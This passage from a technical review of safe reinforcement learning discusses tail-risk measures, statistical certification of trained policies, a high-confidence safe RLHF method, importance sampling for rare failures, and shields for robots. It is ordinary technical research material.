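More hazards generally meant a worse tail, but no setting was tail-safe. The multiplier was 0.06 in every setting. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were within budget and had an average return of 28, which looks promising under the proposed explanation. Repeating the one-hazard run with a larger multiplier might have produced a tail-safe policy, and would have been the most informative run to add.

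The share of episodes within budget doesn't measure how far the others exceed it. The policy with two hazards went over budget in only six of its 100 episodes, but those six must have cost at least 177 on average for CVaR to reach 116.

### Better results in navigation

Chemingui and colleagues reported that SteinGate kept 98.7% of episodes within budget on PointGoal1, but this doesn't establish that the tail is safe. The worst tenth of episodes would consist of the 1.3% over budget and another 8.7% within it. If the episodes within budget had zero cost, the policy would be tail-safe as long as those over budget averaged no more than 192. If the episodes within budget had a cost of 20 each, that limit would drop to 58. The paper doesn't report the average cost of either group.

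Still, keeping nearly 99% of episodes within budget at a moderate return is far better than anything Tetteh and Fleming found on PointGoal1. But the SteinGate figure comes from training episodes, when the policy was still changing and choosing actions partly at random, and from runs of ten million steps instead of one million.

Other papers only partly support the obvious explanation, longer training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) trained several of the same methods for ten million steps on PointGoal1. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) trained PPO-Lagrangian for 35 million steps. All these runs used a budget of 25.

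| Method | After 1 million steps (Tetteh and Fleming) | After longer training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Return 10.2, mean cost 55 | Return 22.8, mean cost 25.5 (Spoor and colleagues, 35 million) |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Return 25.4, mean cost 48 | Return 25.7, mean cost 57 (Eckel and colleagues, 10 million) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Return 25.7, mean cost 47 | Return −1.6, mean cost 27 (Eckel and colleagues, 10 million) |
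| CPO | Return 2.9, mean cost 19 | Return −0.4, mean cost 43 (Eckel and colleagues, 10 million) |

PPO-Lagrangian was much better after longer training, SAC-Lagrangian was about the same, and TRPO-Lagrangian lost all its return. CPO also trained for ten million steps in the SteinGate comparison, where about three quarters of its episodes were over budget and the rest had a return of 19. So on the same task, CPO has produced both a robot that does almost nothing and one that pursues its goals but usually goes over budget. Differences in settings and code must matter at least as much as the number of steps, so a single comparison can't show how CPO or TRPO-Lagrangian generally performs on PointGoal1.

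McCarthy and colleagues did measure CVaR, so their results are harder to reconcile with a general failure in navigation. They shortened PointGoal1 to 400 steps, made each step cover more simulated time and set the budget to 10, the same rate per step as a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps. After five million training steps, with ten runs per method, ORAC had a return of 32.8, a mean cost of 3.9 and a CVaR of 10.0 at q = 0.25. SAC-Lagrangian had a slightly higher return of 35.1, but its mean cost was 15.5 and its CVaR was 31.0.

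Averaging over the worst quarter of episodes makes this test easier than averaging over the worst tenth (q = 0.1), but that can't explain the whole difference. The worst tenth can average at most 2.5 times as much as the worst quarter, so ORAC's CVaR at q = 0.1 was at most 25, or 2.5 times its budget. Tetteh and Fleming's lowest figure for a standard method on PointGoal1 was 4.4 times the budget. Their experiments therefore show that these methods had heavy tails after a million steps with the settings used, but not that navigating around hazards makes a heavy tail unavoidable.

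WCSAC, which uses the same tail penalty as ORAC but explores in the ordinary way, had a return of 32.1 and a CVaR of 10.6, so ORAC's success doesn't show that its exploration method was responsible. It also doesn't show that a tail penalty was necessary, because McCarthy and colleagues did not try SAC-Lagrangian with a lower budget. On PointButton1, ORAC and WCSAC both slightly exceeded the budget when they aimed to keep the worst quarter of episodes within it.

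Their small maze gives clearer evidence that a tail penalty can matter. The short route costs 2 when it is unguarded and 20 when a guard is present, while the long route always costs 4. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short route averages 4.7, just within the budget of 5, but its CVaR at q = 0.05 is 20. SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in all ten training runs, as expected of a method that limits only the mean cost. WCSAC learned the long route in six runs and ORAC in all ten. With a guard in only 10% of episodes, WCSAC learned it in three runs and ORAC in eight. In some runs with a tail penalty, the agent became so cautious that it got stuck and took neither route.

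### How the budget changes the comparison

The choice of budget can matter as much as the choice of method. Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks, and plotted the highest return available at each mean cost. Where this curve is steep, a slightly tighter budget greatly reduces the return.

On PointGoal1, lowering the cost budget from 25 to 10 reduced PPO-Lagrangian's return from 22.8 to 6.6. On PointCircle1, where the robot circles within boundaries, the same change made almost no difference, with a return of about 42 under both budgets. The steep drop on PointGoal1 helps explain why tail safety reduced return so much there. A mean cost of 2.5 would guarantee tail safety, but at least for PPO-Lagrangian, most of the return was already gone at a budget of 10.

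Spoor and colleagues also compared the ordinary multiplier update with the three-term controller of Stooke and colleagues, and neither was consistently better. On PointGoal1 with a budget of 10, the controller had a return of 22.3 but a mean cost of 27.5. On PointPush1 with a budget of 25, the controller stayed within budget and had a higher return than the ordinary update, which exceeded it. The study reports only mean costs, so it doesn't show which update better limits rare, costly episodes.

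Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive cost budget makes no sense when any violation is a catastrophe, so they set it to zero. Each update must achieve at least a fixed fraction, here 75%, of the largest cost reduction that the trust region allows, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. They prove that the method converges to the lowest possible cost when there are finitely many states and actions and every update is exact. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks they use.

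In one benchmark comparison, SB-TRPO and ten other methods trained for 20 million steps on seven tasks, with five runs each. Raising the other methods' budget from 0 to 15 made them less safe on the easier tasks without earning them much more reward. On the harder tasks, their rewards rose modestly and their safety clearly fell.

### Which findings depend on the measure

The gap between navigation and velocity tasks also appears with a measure other than CVaR. Wagner and colleagues report the share of episodes with no cost, a stricter standard than staying within a budget of 25. SB-TRPO reached 100% on Hopper and 98% on a swimming task with a speed limit, but only 68% on PointGoal2. No method exceeded 88% on PointGoal2, and those above 80% all had average returns of zero or less. Wagner and colleagues therefore recommend adding safeguards when deploying a policy trained with SB-TRPO.

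Like the share of episodes within budget, this measure ignores the size of violations. SB-TRPO's mean cost on PointGoal2 was 18, but only 32% of episodes had any cost, so the average among those was about 56. CPO had violations in fewer episodes, 14%, but their average cost was higher, at about 66.

The ranking of methods changes with the measure. On PointGoal2, CUP had the highest average return, 7.2, but 85% of its episodes contained a violation. FOCOPS had the highest "safe reward", which counts the return of every episode with a violation as zero. C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, had the highest share of episodes without cost, but its return was −2.5. SB-TRPO had the highest safe reward only among methods with at least half of their episodes without cost, a threshold that Wagner and colleagues chose.

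All these measures add up or count violations regardless of their order. Eckel and colleagues propose a measure of how long violations last, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each batch of training episodes, they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, divide it by the episode's length and keep the highest value in the batch. EMCC is the average of these values over a period of training. In the experiments, they averaged only the worst tenth of batches in each third of training.

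In the last third of training on PointGoal1, EMCC was 0.10 for SAC-Lagrangian and 0.39 for TRPO-Lagrangian, or 100 and 390 consecutive unsafe steps out of 1,000. In tests after training, however, TRPO-Lagrangian had less than half the mean cost of SAC-Lagrangian. These results are consistent with the SAC-Lagrangian robot often cutting through hazards on its way to the goal, and the TRPO-Lagrangian robot making no progress and sometimes getting stuck.

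But the comparison is not quite fair, because TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes per batch and SAC-Lagrangian only one, and the highest of ten values tends to be larger than a single value. The same problem affects other comparisons in the paper between these two groups of methods.

This objection does not apply to one reversal. Eckel and colleagues designed a simple task in which the agent must avoid a circular zone. In its hardest version, CPO and WCSAC both incurred cost on 11% of training steps. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, even though CPO had the larger batches. The two methods were equally safe during training by total cost, but WCSAC, which has a tail penalty, had much longer violations. That makes it more dangerous if one long violation does more harm than several short ones. This is probably true for a robot that overheats, but when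 a robot hits a person, the first step of contact may do the most harm.

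## How much can test episodes and training runs show?

If a trained policy stays within its budget in every test episode, the result may still be luck. Suppose its true violation rate is p. The chance of N independent episodes without a violation is then (1 − p)^N. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

This bound is 13.9% for 20 clean episodes, 2.95% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000. For larger N it is close to 3/N, so a claim of at most one violation in a million episodes needs about 3 million clean ones.

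Weaker claims need far fewer episodes. Twenty-nine episodes without a violation are enough to claim with 95% confidence that at most 10% of episodes exceed the budget, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. If one episode contains a violation, the tester needs 46. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which covers such cases, is the largest violation rate that would still produce so few violations at least 5% of the time.

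The tester has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because someone who keeps testing until 29 episodes in a row are clean will eventually succeed with almost any policy. The episodes must also be independent draws from the conditions the claim is about. Running 100 episodes on each of ten obstacle layouts does not produce 1,000 independent episodes.

Showing that a policy is bad takes fewer episodes. Sixteen violations in 100 episodes are enough to conclude, again with 95% confidence, that more than 10% of episodes exceed the budget, and therefore that CVaR at q = 0.1 exceeds it too. The 100 episodes per policy that Tetteh and Fleming ran can therefore show that a policy's tail is bad, but they are too few to certify a good one.

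### Why CVaR needs more episodes

CVaR depends on the size of costs that the tester may never have seen. Suppose an episode's cost can range from 0 to 1,000, and a policy incurs a cost of 1,000 slightly more often than once in 400 episodes and no cost otherwise. Its CVaR at q = 0.1 is just over 25, yet it has about an 8% chance of producing 1,000 cost-free episodes in a row. A test that passed policies after 1,000 cost-free episodes would therefore pass this one too often for 95% confidence. Unless the tester can assume more about the costs than their maximum, any valid test of CVaR ≤ 25 at that confidence level needs about 1,200 episodes, even if all of them are cost-free.

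A general method starts from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With 95% confidence, it guarantees that the true share of episodes above any cost level exceeds the observed share by at most

ε = √(ln 20 / (2N))

and this holds for all cost levels at once. In the worst case, a share ε of all episodes has the maximum cost of 1,000 and the test happened to miss them. They would fill a fraction ε/q of the worst share q, so they could add up to 1,000ε/q to the CVaR. The table compares this with the margin for mean cost from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities.

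| Test episodes | Margin for mean cost | Margin for CVaR at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 122 | Vacuous |
| 10,000 | 12 | 122 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 12 |

With 100 episodes, ε is 0.122, which exceeds the 0.1 probability of the worst tenth, so the bound on CVaR is 1,000. Estimating CVaR at q = 0.1 takes 100 times as many episodes as estimating the mean with the same margin.

*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives its upper bound from the DKW inequality in this way. The bound is slightly tighter than adding the full margin to the observed CVaR, because the imagined costs of 1,000 push some of the observed costs out of the worst tenth. In most of the paper's experiments, it was also significantly tighter than an earlier bound by Brown. Brown's bound requires costs with a continuous distribution, so it does not apply to violation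 counts. However, the 2019 bound's margin grows in proportion to 1/q, while Brown's grows in proportion to 1/√q, so reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first by 10 and the second by about 3. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) likewise describes the 2019 bound as very sharp in practice but suboptimal in its dependence on the tail share.

The margins would be ten times as large if an episode could cost 10,000 instead of 1,000. The 2019 paper stated that its upper bound did not depend on this maximum, an error that Thomas (2020) corrected in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. If costs have no maximum, the tester has to assume something about the tail instead. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) assumes that the probability of high costs falls off at least exponentially, and *Concentration bounds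 for CVaR estimation* (2020) also covers heavier tails under a condition on their moments. Test episodes can't confirm such assumptions because they concern costs that nobody has observed.

For a policy that is rarely costly, counting gives a much better bound. Suppose that the tester picks a cost level of 10 beforehand and that none of 10,000 episodes exceeds it. With 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of episodes then cost more than 10, and none can cost more than 1,000. Setting b = 10 in the formula for CVaR from the second section gives

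CVaR ≤ 10 + 0.0003 × 990 / 0.1 ≈ 13

The DKW method gives at least 122 for the same data. It allows the same error at every cost level, even though an observed share is much more precise when the true share is close to zero.

*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) bound the CVaR of one distribution using samples from another, given a limit on how much the two can differ. Both contain the bound of Thomas and Learned-Miller as a special case. In principle, a tester could use these results to carry a finding from a simulator over to a real robot, but even a small mismatch between the two can allow a large difference in CVaR. If the share of episodes above some cost level can differ by 0.01 between simulator and reality, CVaR at q = 0.1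 can differ by up to 100.

### What the next training run might do

All of these bounds apply to one frozen policy. A claim about a training method is also a claim about policies from future runs, so the sample size is the number of training runs, however many episodes each policy is tested on. If five out of five runs produce safe policies, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 45% of runs produce an unsafe one. Ten safe runs out of ten lower the bound to 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 out of 59.

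Five training runs can miss a common failure. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the random seed. On a task where the agent swings up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed. At that rate, there is a 17% chance that five runs would show no failures. The study measured returns, not costs, so it doesn't show how often safe training methods fail, but those methods build on the same algorithms.

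The usual error bars do not reveal such failures either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) popularized reporting the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, with a confidence interval computed by resampling the runs. As Tanaka and Mahmood point out, this interval shows how precisely researchers know the average. It shrinks towards zero as they add runs, while the share of failed runs stays the same. The interquartile mean has a further drawback for safety because it discards the worst quarter of the results, which would include both failures if two of eight runs ended in disaster.

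A standard deviation can mislead as well. If 70% of runs return 800 and 30% return zero, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367, so an error bar of one standard deviation extends down only to 193 and excludes the failed runs. Tanaka and Mahmood found this pattern in the pendulum results. They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs and plotting the runs at those percentiles individually. This is good advice for a study with 100 runs, but five runs are too few to estimate a 5th percentile.

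Costs also vary between training runs. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, trained policies to imitate recorded episodes that a filter had selected as safe. On PointCircle1, with a budget of 25, the average cost over five training runs was 21. Three of the five policies had mean costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two exceeded the budget, at 27.6 and 59.1. The average is therefore of little use to someone deploying a single policy. Haroon and Fleming also tested whether properties of the selected data could predict the bad runs. Each property explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost, so they concluded that the only way to find a bad policy is to run it.

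### Other environments

A test also provides no evidence about conditions it did not include. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 episodes for each of 12 frozen policies in every setting they tested. The policies came from four training methods on three *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks, with one training run for each combination of method and task. An episode counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete the task or if its cost exceeded 100, four times the budget used in training. A policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%.

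On PointGoal1, the policy trained with TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 2.9% of episodes, which was low enough to pass. Adding random errors to its actions hardly changed that rate, but adding sensor noise as well raised it to 68%. On CarGoal1, the policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian went over budget in 3.7% of episodes without sensor noise and 18.5% with a small amount of it. GS and colleagues therefore report the range of noise within which each policy passes, but a buyer still has to know how much noise the real robot will encounter.

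Testers can derive a guarantee for environments in which a policy has never been run if they can sample environments as well as episodes. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first draws a random set of environments and runs the policy many times in each. From these runs, the method computes a lower bound on the policy's average performance in each environment, then counts how many of the bounds meet the requirement. It uses this count to calculate a lower limit on the share of new environments in which the policy's average performance meets the requirement, allowing for the chance that a few of the bounds are wrong.

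The number of environments limits what this method can prove. With the settings that Schnitzer and colleagues used, even if a policy passes in all 200 sampled environments, their formula can guarantee that it will meet the requirement in only about 93% of new ones. More episodes per environment would not raise this figure. The guarantee also requires new environments to come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, which is usually not the case when a policy moves from a simulator to the real world. Schnitzer and colleagues leave that case to future work.

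### Choosing the policy that tested best

Suppose a team trains 20 policies, each with a true violation rate of 10%, and tests each on 29 episodes. Each policy has a 4.7% chance of completing all 29 without a violation, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 62%. If the team then deploys a policy with a clean record and claims 95% confidence that its violation rate is below 10%, the test results don't support that claim, because the team was likely to find a clean record even though every policy's true rate is 10%.

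The same thing happens when researchers keep the best checkpoint of a training run or adjust a multiplier until the test results look good. Each time they check the test results, it becomes more likely that a bad policy will score well by chance.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of comparisons. With 20 policies, each has to pass at an error of 0.25% instead of 5%, which takes 57 clean episodes per policy, or 1,140 in total. It takes fewer episodes to use the first set only to choose a policy and then test that policy on 29 new ones. The second test needs no correction because the choice was final before it began.

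The correction changed one of GS and colleagues' results from a pass to a fail. On CarGoal1, the policy trained with TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes. Without the correction, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 4.9% at the 90% confidence they used, which would pass. But they tested each policy under nine combinations of noise and wanted all nine bounds to hold at once, so they used the corrected bound of 5.1%, which was too high to pass.

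### A guarantee for any training method

A held-out safety test can provide a statistical guarantee for a policy trained with any heuristic, including a tail-risk penalty with no proof behind it. The developers freeze the policy, fix the claim, the confidence level and the number of episodes, and then run the policy on episodes that played no part in training or selection. They deploy it only if the upper bound on its cost or violation rate is within the limit. The proof uses only the test, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how they trained the policy.

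Training still determines whether the policy passes. On the Ant velocity task of GS and colleagues, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian each trained a policy with a multiplier and a budget of 25. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy never exceeded a cost of 100 in 10,000 episodes, which puts its violation rate below 0.05% after the correction. The PPO-Lagrangian policy exceeded 100 in 80% of episodes.

Haroon and Fleming tested the mean cost of 75 policies, five for each of 15 tasks, against budgets of 20 or 25, using 2,000 new episodes per policy. At the 90% confidence they chose, Hoeffding's inequality would have left a margin of 24, so hardly any policy could have passed. They instead used an inequality by Maurer and Pontil, whose margin shrinks when the observed costs vary little. At best, this margin is about 3.5 with 2,000 episodes and 71 with 100. All five policies passed on ten of the 15 tasks.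 The 90% confidence applies to each certificate separately, and they do not claim that all the certificates are correct at once.

These certificates cover only the mean, so they don't show how bad the worst episodes can be. Even policies that imitated only episodes known to be safe exceeded the budget in about a quarter of their episodes.

A t-test would have been risky here. Suppose a policy has a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 38 on average and zero in the rest, so its mean cost is 26, which exceeds a budget of 25. There is a 26% chance that 50 test episodes include no costly episode. All 50 costs would then be zero, and with no variation among them, the policy would pass the t-test with an estimated mean cost of zero. The test would therefore be wrong at least 26% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

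If a safety test has an allowed error of 10%, at most 10% of tests of unsafe policies end in a pass, but more than 10% of the policies that pass can still be unsafe. Haroon and Fleming measured this difference for another certificate in the same paper, which limits the share of over-budget episodes in the training data. They repeated the procedure thousands of times per task with an allowed error of 10%. On PointGoal1 it issued a certificate in 65% of attempts, and 7% of those certificates were false. On PointGoal2 it issued one in only 5% of attempts, and nearly all of those were false. False certificates made up less than 10% of all attempts on each task, so both results respect the limit. A pass is therefore less convincing from a team whose policies nearly always fail.

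### The Seldonian procedure

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), which Philip Thomas and colleagues followed with a journal article in 2019, builds the held-out test into the learning algorithm itself. The user of a Seldonian algorithm supplies a measure g of unwanted behaviour, defined so that g ≤ 0 is acceptable, and an allowed error δ. The algorithm then works as follows:

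1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to train a candidate, and may use any method to do so.
3. It uses the second part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's g that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

The algorithm can return an unacceptable candidate only if g is above zero while the bound is at or below zero. The bound is then wrong, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof requires the candidate to be final before the algorithm uses the second part of the data. If the developers get no solution, adjust the training and try again with the same test data, they break this condition because the earlier test result has influenced the new candidate. If they use new data for each attempt, every attempt adds up to another δ to the chance that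 they eventually accept an unsafe candidate.

"No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition. This makes sense when an older system that already works can stay in use, but less so when something has to control the robot in the meantime.

### High-confidence safe RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the second model rates highly. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, learns two such models from separate comparisons, a reward model that rates helpfulness and a cost model that rates harmfulness. It then maximises average reward while using a Lagrangian multiplier to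 keep average cost at or below zero.

Chittepu and colleagues changed the training constraint so that the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the limit, and they added a safety test after training. The extra margin makes the candidate model more likely to pass the test. For the test, the algorithm collects the candidate's responses to held-out prompts, scores them with the cost model and uses a t-test to compute an upper bound on the average cost. Under their theorem, the probability that the algorithm returns a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ.

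The theorem assumes that the test average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts unless a few responses have extreme costs. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that needs only bounded costs. They also assume that prompts in use follow the same distribution as test prompts, but acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

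The guarantee applies only to costs as scored by the learned cost model. If that model gives a harmful response a low cost, the test counts the response as harmless, and testing more prompts doesn't correct the error. The limit also applies to the average cost. Unlike the costs in robot tasks, these costs can be negative, so many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones.

Nothing in Chittepu and colleagues' training ties a cost of zero to the boundary between harmful and harmless responses. Their cost model learns only from differences between two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the cost of every response would fit the comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out.

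One experiment repeated the whole procedure 30 times with a small language model and an allowed error of 10%. None of the 30 results was unsafe according to the cost model. By the bound at the start of this section, 30 clean trials put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the claimed 10% limit. However, the trials were not fully independent because they reused resampled data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that training produced acceptable candidates, but not that the test would reject an unsafe one.

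A second experiment tested five limits, with one trial for each. Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. The margin in the training constraint may explain this difference. The safety test can't explain it, at least as written in the paper, because it compares the upper bound with zero regardless of the limit. With a limit of −12, it would pass a model with an average cost of −1.

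### Conformal and PAC certificates

Several recent papers use conformal prediction, which relies on ranking episodes by cost. If 20 episodes come from the same distribution in random order, there is at most a 5% chance that the last one has the highest cost. So after 19 test episodes, there is at least a 95% chance that the next episode will cost no more than the highest cost so far.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of 19 episodes that the tester might have drawn, including unlucky ones. To be 95% confident that the maximum from this particular test covers at least 95% of future episodes, the tester needs 59 episodes. This second guarantee is considerably stronger, although the two look alike in an abstract.

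*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the ranking argument to the error of a robot's model along a whole trajectory. For a fixed policy, the error on a new trajectory stays below the calibrated threshold with probability at least 1 − α, and the safety proof holds only for trajectories where the error stays below it. Changing the policy changes the trajectories, so the proof for an updated policy relies on a new threshold.

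*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) ranks policies instead of episodes. It calibrates a predictor of violation probability on a set of policies and then limits the chance of approving an unsafe new one. This guarantee requires the new policy to be a typical draw from the same source as the calibration policies. The paper notes that selection bias breaks this premise, so a team that submits only its best-looking policy loses the guarantee.

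PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds have the stronger form, with a limit on the violation probability and a separate confidence level. The Clopper–Pearson bound is an example. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses sampled trajectories to find a region where such a bound holds, then trains the agent further on states that look unsafe. The extra training may well help, but it produces a new policy, which needs a new bound.

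Certificates of this kind can be used to accept or reject a policy but not to repair it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) similarly notes that Seldonian algorithms can certify the solution they return but cannot regulate a policy someone else has already trained.

### Searching for failures

Supporting a claim of one failure in a million episodes takes three million test episodes, which is too many for most real robots and many simulators. Testers can reduce the number by making dangerous conditions more common in the test and correcting for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. They weight each failure by the probability of its conditions in normal operation divided by their probability in the test, then add the weights and divide by the total number of test episodes.

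For example, suppose a robot can fall only in strong gusts, which occur in one episode out of 10,000, and it falls in 1% of them. It then falls once in a million episodes. To estimate this rate to within about 10%, testers need about 100 falls, which takes 100 million ordinary episodes. If they simulate a gust in every episode and weight each fall by 1/10,000, they need only 10,000 episodes. If a robot never falls in 299 simulated gusts, testers can be 95% confident that it falls in at most 1% of gusts, and so in at most one episode in a million.

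The saving depends on two assumptions. The first is that the testers know how often gusts occur, since a tenfold error in that frequency changes the result tenfold. The second is that the test includes every condition in which the robot can fail. If the robot also slips on wet floors in calm weather once in 10,000 episodes, and the test leaves out that condition, the true failure rate is about 100 times the certified one. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states the second assumption formally as a requirement that the test distribution give some probability to every failure.

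Giving such failures only a tiny probability doesn't help much. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates rare failures of language-model agents, calls this problem under-coverage. A neglected kind of failure rarely turns up but has an enormous weight when it does, so the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high. This can happen even when the test finds many failures of another kind, which may give the testers false confidence.

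Much of the recent work therefore concerns how to choose which conditions to test. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) addresses failures that occur in separate regions, where a simple search wastes many samples on the harmless area between them. It first maps the conditions to a space where the regions are easier to cover, and tests this on simulated racing and on a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adapts its search as it runs to concentrate on critical starting conditions. In *DEPLOY-RL*, sampling near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe conditions took 152 episodes and wrongly approved 4.4% of cases, compared with 400 episodes and 8.6% for grid or random sampling.

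Adversarial testing also looks for failures but usually doesn't weight them. A single crash disproves the claim that a policy never crashes and gives developers something to fix. But it doesn't show how often crashes happen in normal use, and a search that finds no crashes may have been a poor search. GS and colleagues combined the two approaches by disturbing the robot's sensor readings and actions within fixed limits and then counting failures over 10,000 episodes. On the Ant task, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy passed under some of these attacks, while the PPO-Lagrangian policy passed under none. Each certified failure rate applies only to the attack used to measure it, and a different attack within the same limits could cause more failures.

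## What do shields and verification guarantee, and on what assumptions?

A shield checks every action before execution and blocks or replaces any it can't show to be safe. A held-out safety test can reject a finished policy, but it can't stop individual actions. The shield alone provides the guarantee, which already holds during training. Designers need a model of the robot and its surroundings to build the shield, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

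### From unsafe states to blocked actions

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how to compute a shield for a system with finitely many states:

1. The designers list the unsafe states, such as every position inside a building.
2. They write a model that gives, for each state and action, all the states that could come next.
3. A program marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a state already marked, and repeats this until it finds no more.
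4. In every unmarked state, the shield allows exactly those actions that cannot lead to a marked one.

Each unmarked state has at least one allowed action, because otherwise step 3 would have marked it. An allowed action always leads to another unmarked state. An agent that starts in an unmarked state therefore never reaches an unsafe one, however long it runs.

In the survey's running example, a delivery drone moves between the cells of a grid, and wind can push it off course. From one cell near a building, flying either north or east could end in a collision if the wind interferes, so the program marks that cell as dangerous. It ignores how likely a collision is and assumes the wind will always push the drone in the worst possible direction. The guarantee is therefore absolute, but the shield can be very cautious.

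In one demonstration, the drone had to avoid a second drone that was modeled as trying to hit it. Averaged over five training runs, the agent with a shield learned the delivery task much faster than the agent without one, and it never collided. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

The survey also stresses that, even with such a proof, a shield that keeps the drone out of every state marked as a collision can't ensure that a camera recognises an obstacle. The shield also won't protect against a state that the model wrongly lists as harmless.

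### When the model is wrong

A braking example shows how a correct proof can fail to prevent an accident. A vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards a line it must not cross. In the shield's model, the brakes decelerate it at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration, so the vehicle needs 100/10 = 10 m to stop. A state is dangerous if the stopping distance is greater than the distance to the line.

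The shield checks ten times a second. When the vehicle is 10.5 m from the line, the policy selects "keep driving". A tenth of a second later, the vehicle would be 9.5 m away and need 10 m to stop, so the shield blocks the action and brakes. In the model, the vehicle stops half a metre before the line.

If the true deceleration is only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, the vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop. It crosses the line at 4 m/s and stops 2 m beyond it. The proof is correct and the shield worked as designed, but the proof assumed stronger braking than the vehicle achieved.

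The remedy is to compute the shield with the worst-case deceleration. If engineers can show that the brakes always achieve at least 4 m/s², a shield computed with that value starts braking before the distance falls below 12.5 m. The guarantee then holds whenever the true deceleration is at least 4 m/s².

A shield that assumes weak braking to allow for ice also slows the vehicle on dry roads. If obstacles can appear 10 m ahead, the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop in time is √(2a × 10), where a is its braking deceleration in m/s². This is 10 m/s for a = 5, 8.9 m/s for a = 4 and 6.3 m/s for a = 2. Assuming a = 2 rather than a = 5 therefore makes the vehicle more than a third slower. An ice sensor would let the shield assume a higher value in dry weather, but the guarantee would then depend on the sensor.

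*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hanna Krasowski and colleagues, calls for a "conformant" model, which covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. Such a model can be much simpler than the real system if it is conservative. Engineers can check the model against recordings of the real system, but this only shows that it covers the recorded behaviour.

Designers often weaken the specification because no shield can prevent every accident. Under "legal safety", for example, collisions that other road users cause don't count as violations, so a stationary car counts as safe even if another car hits it.

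### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to stop an agent from taking unsafe actions. Suppose a vehicle's policy can choose any acceleration between −5 and 3 m/s², but only values of −1 or below are currently safe.

- With replacement, the shield substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the policy's proposal. If the policy proposes 2, the shield might apply full braking at −5 or pick a random value between −5 and −1.
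- With projection, the shield executes the safe action closest to the proposal, here −1.
- With masking, the policy can only choose from the safe actions in the first place.

Projection, masking and replacement give the same guarantee but affect learning differently. Projection turns every unsafe proposal into an action at the edge of the safe range, so the agent tries those actions far more often than others. Masking avoids this but requires the full set of safe actions in each state, whereas replacement can work with a single backup action.

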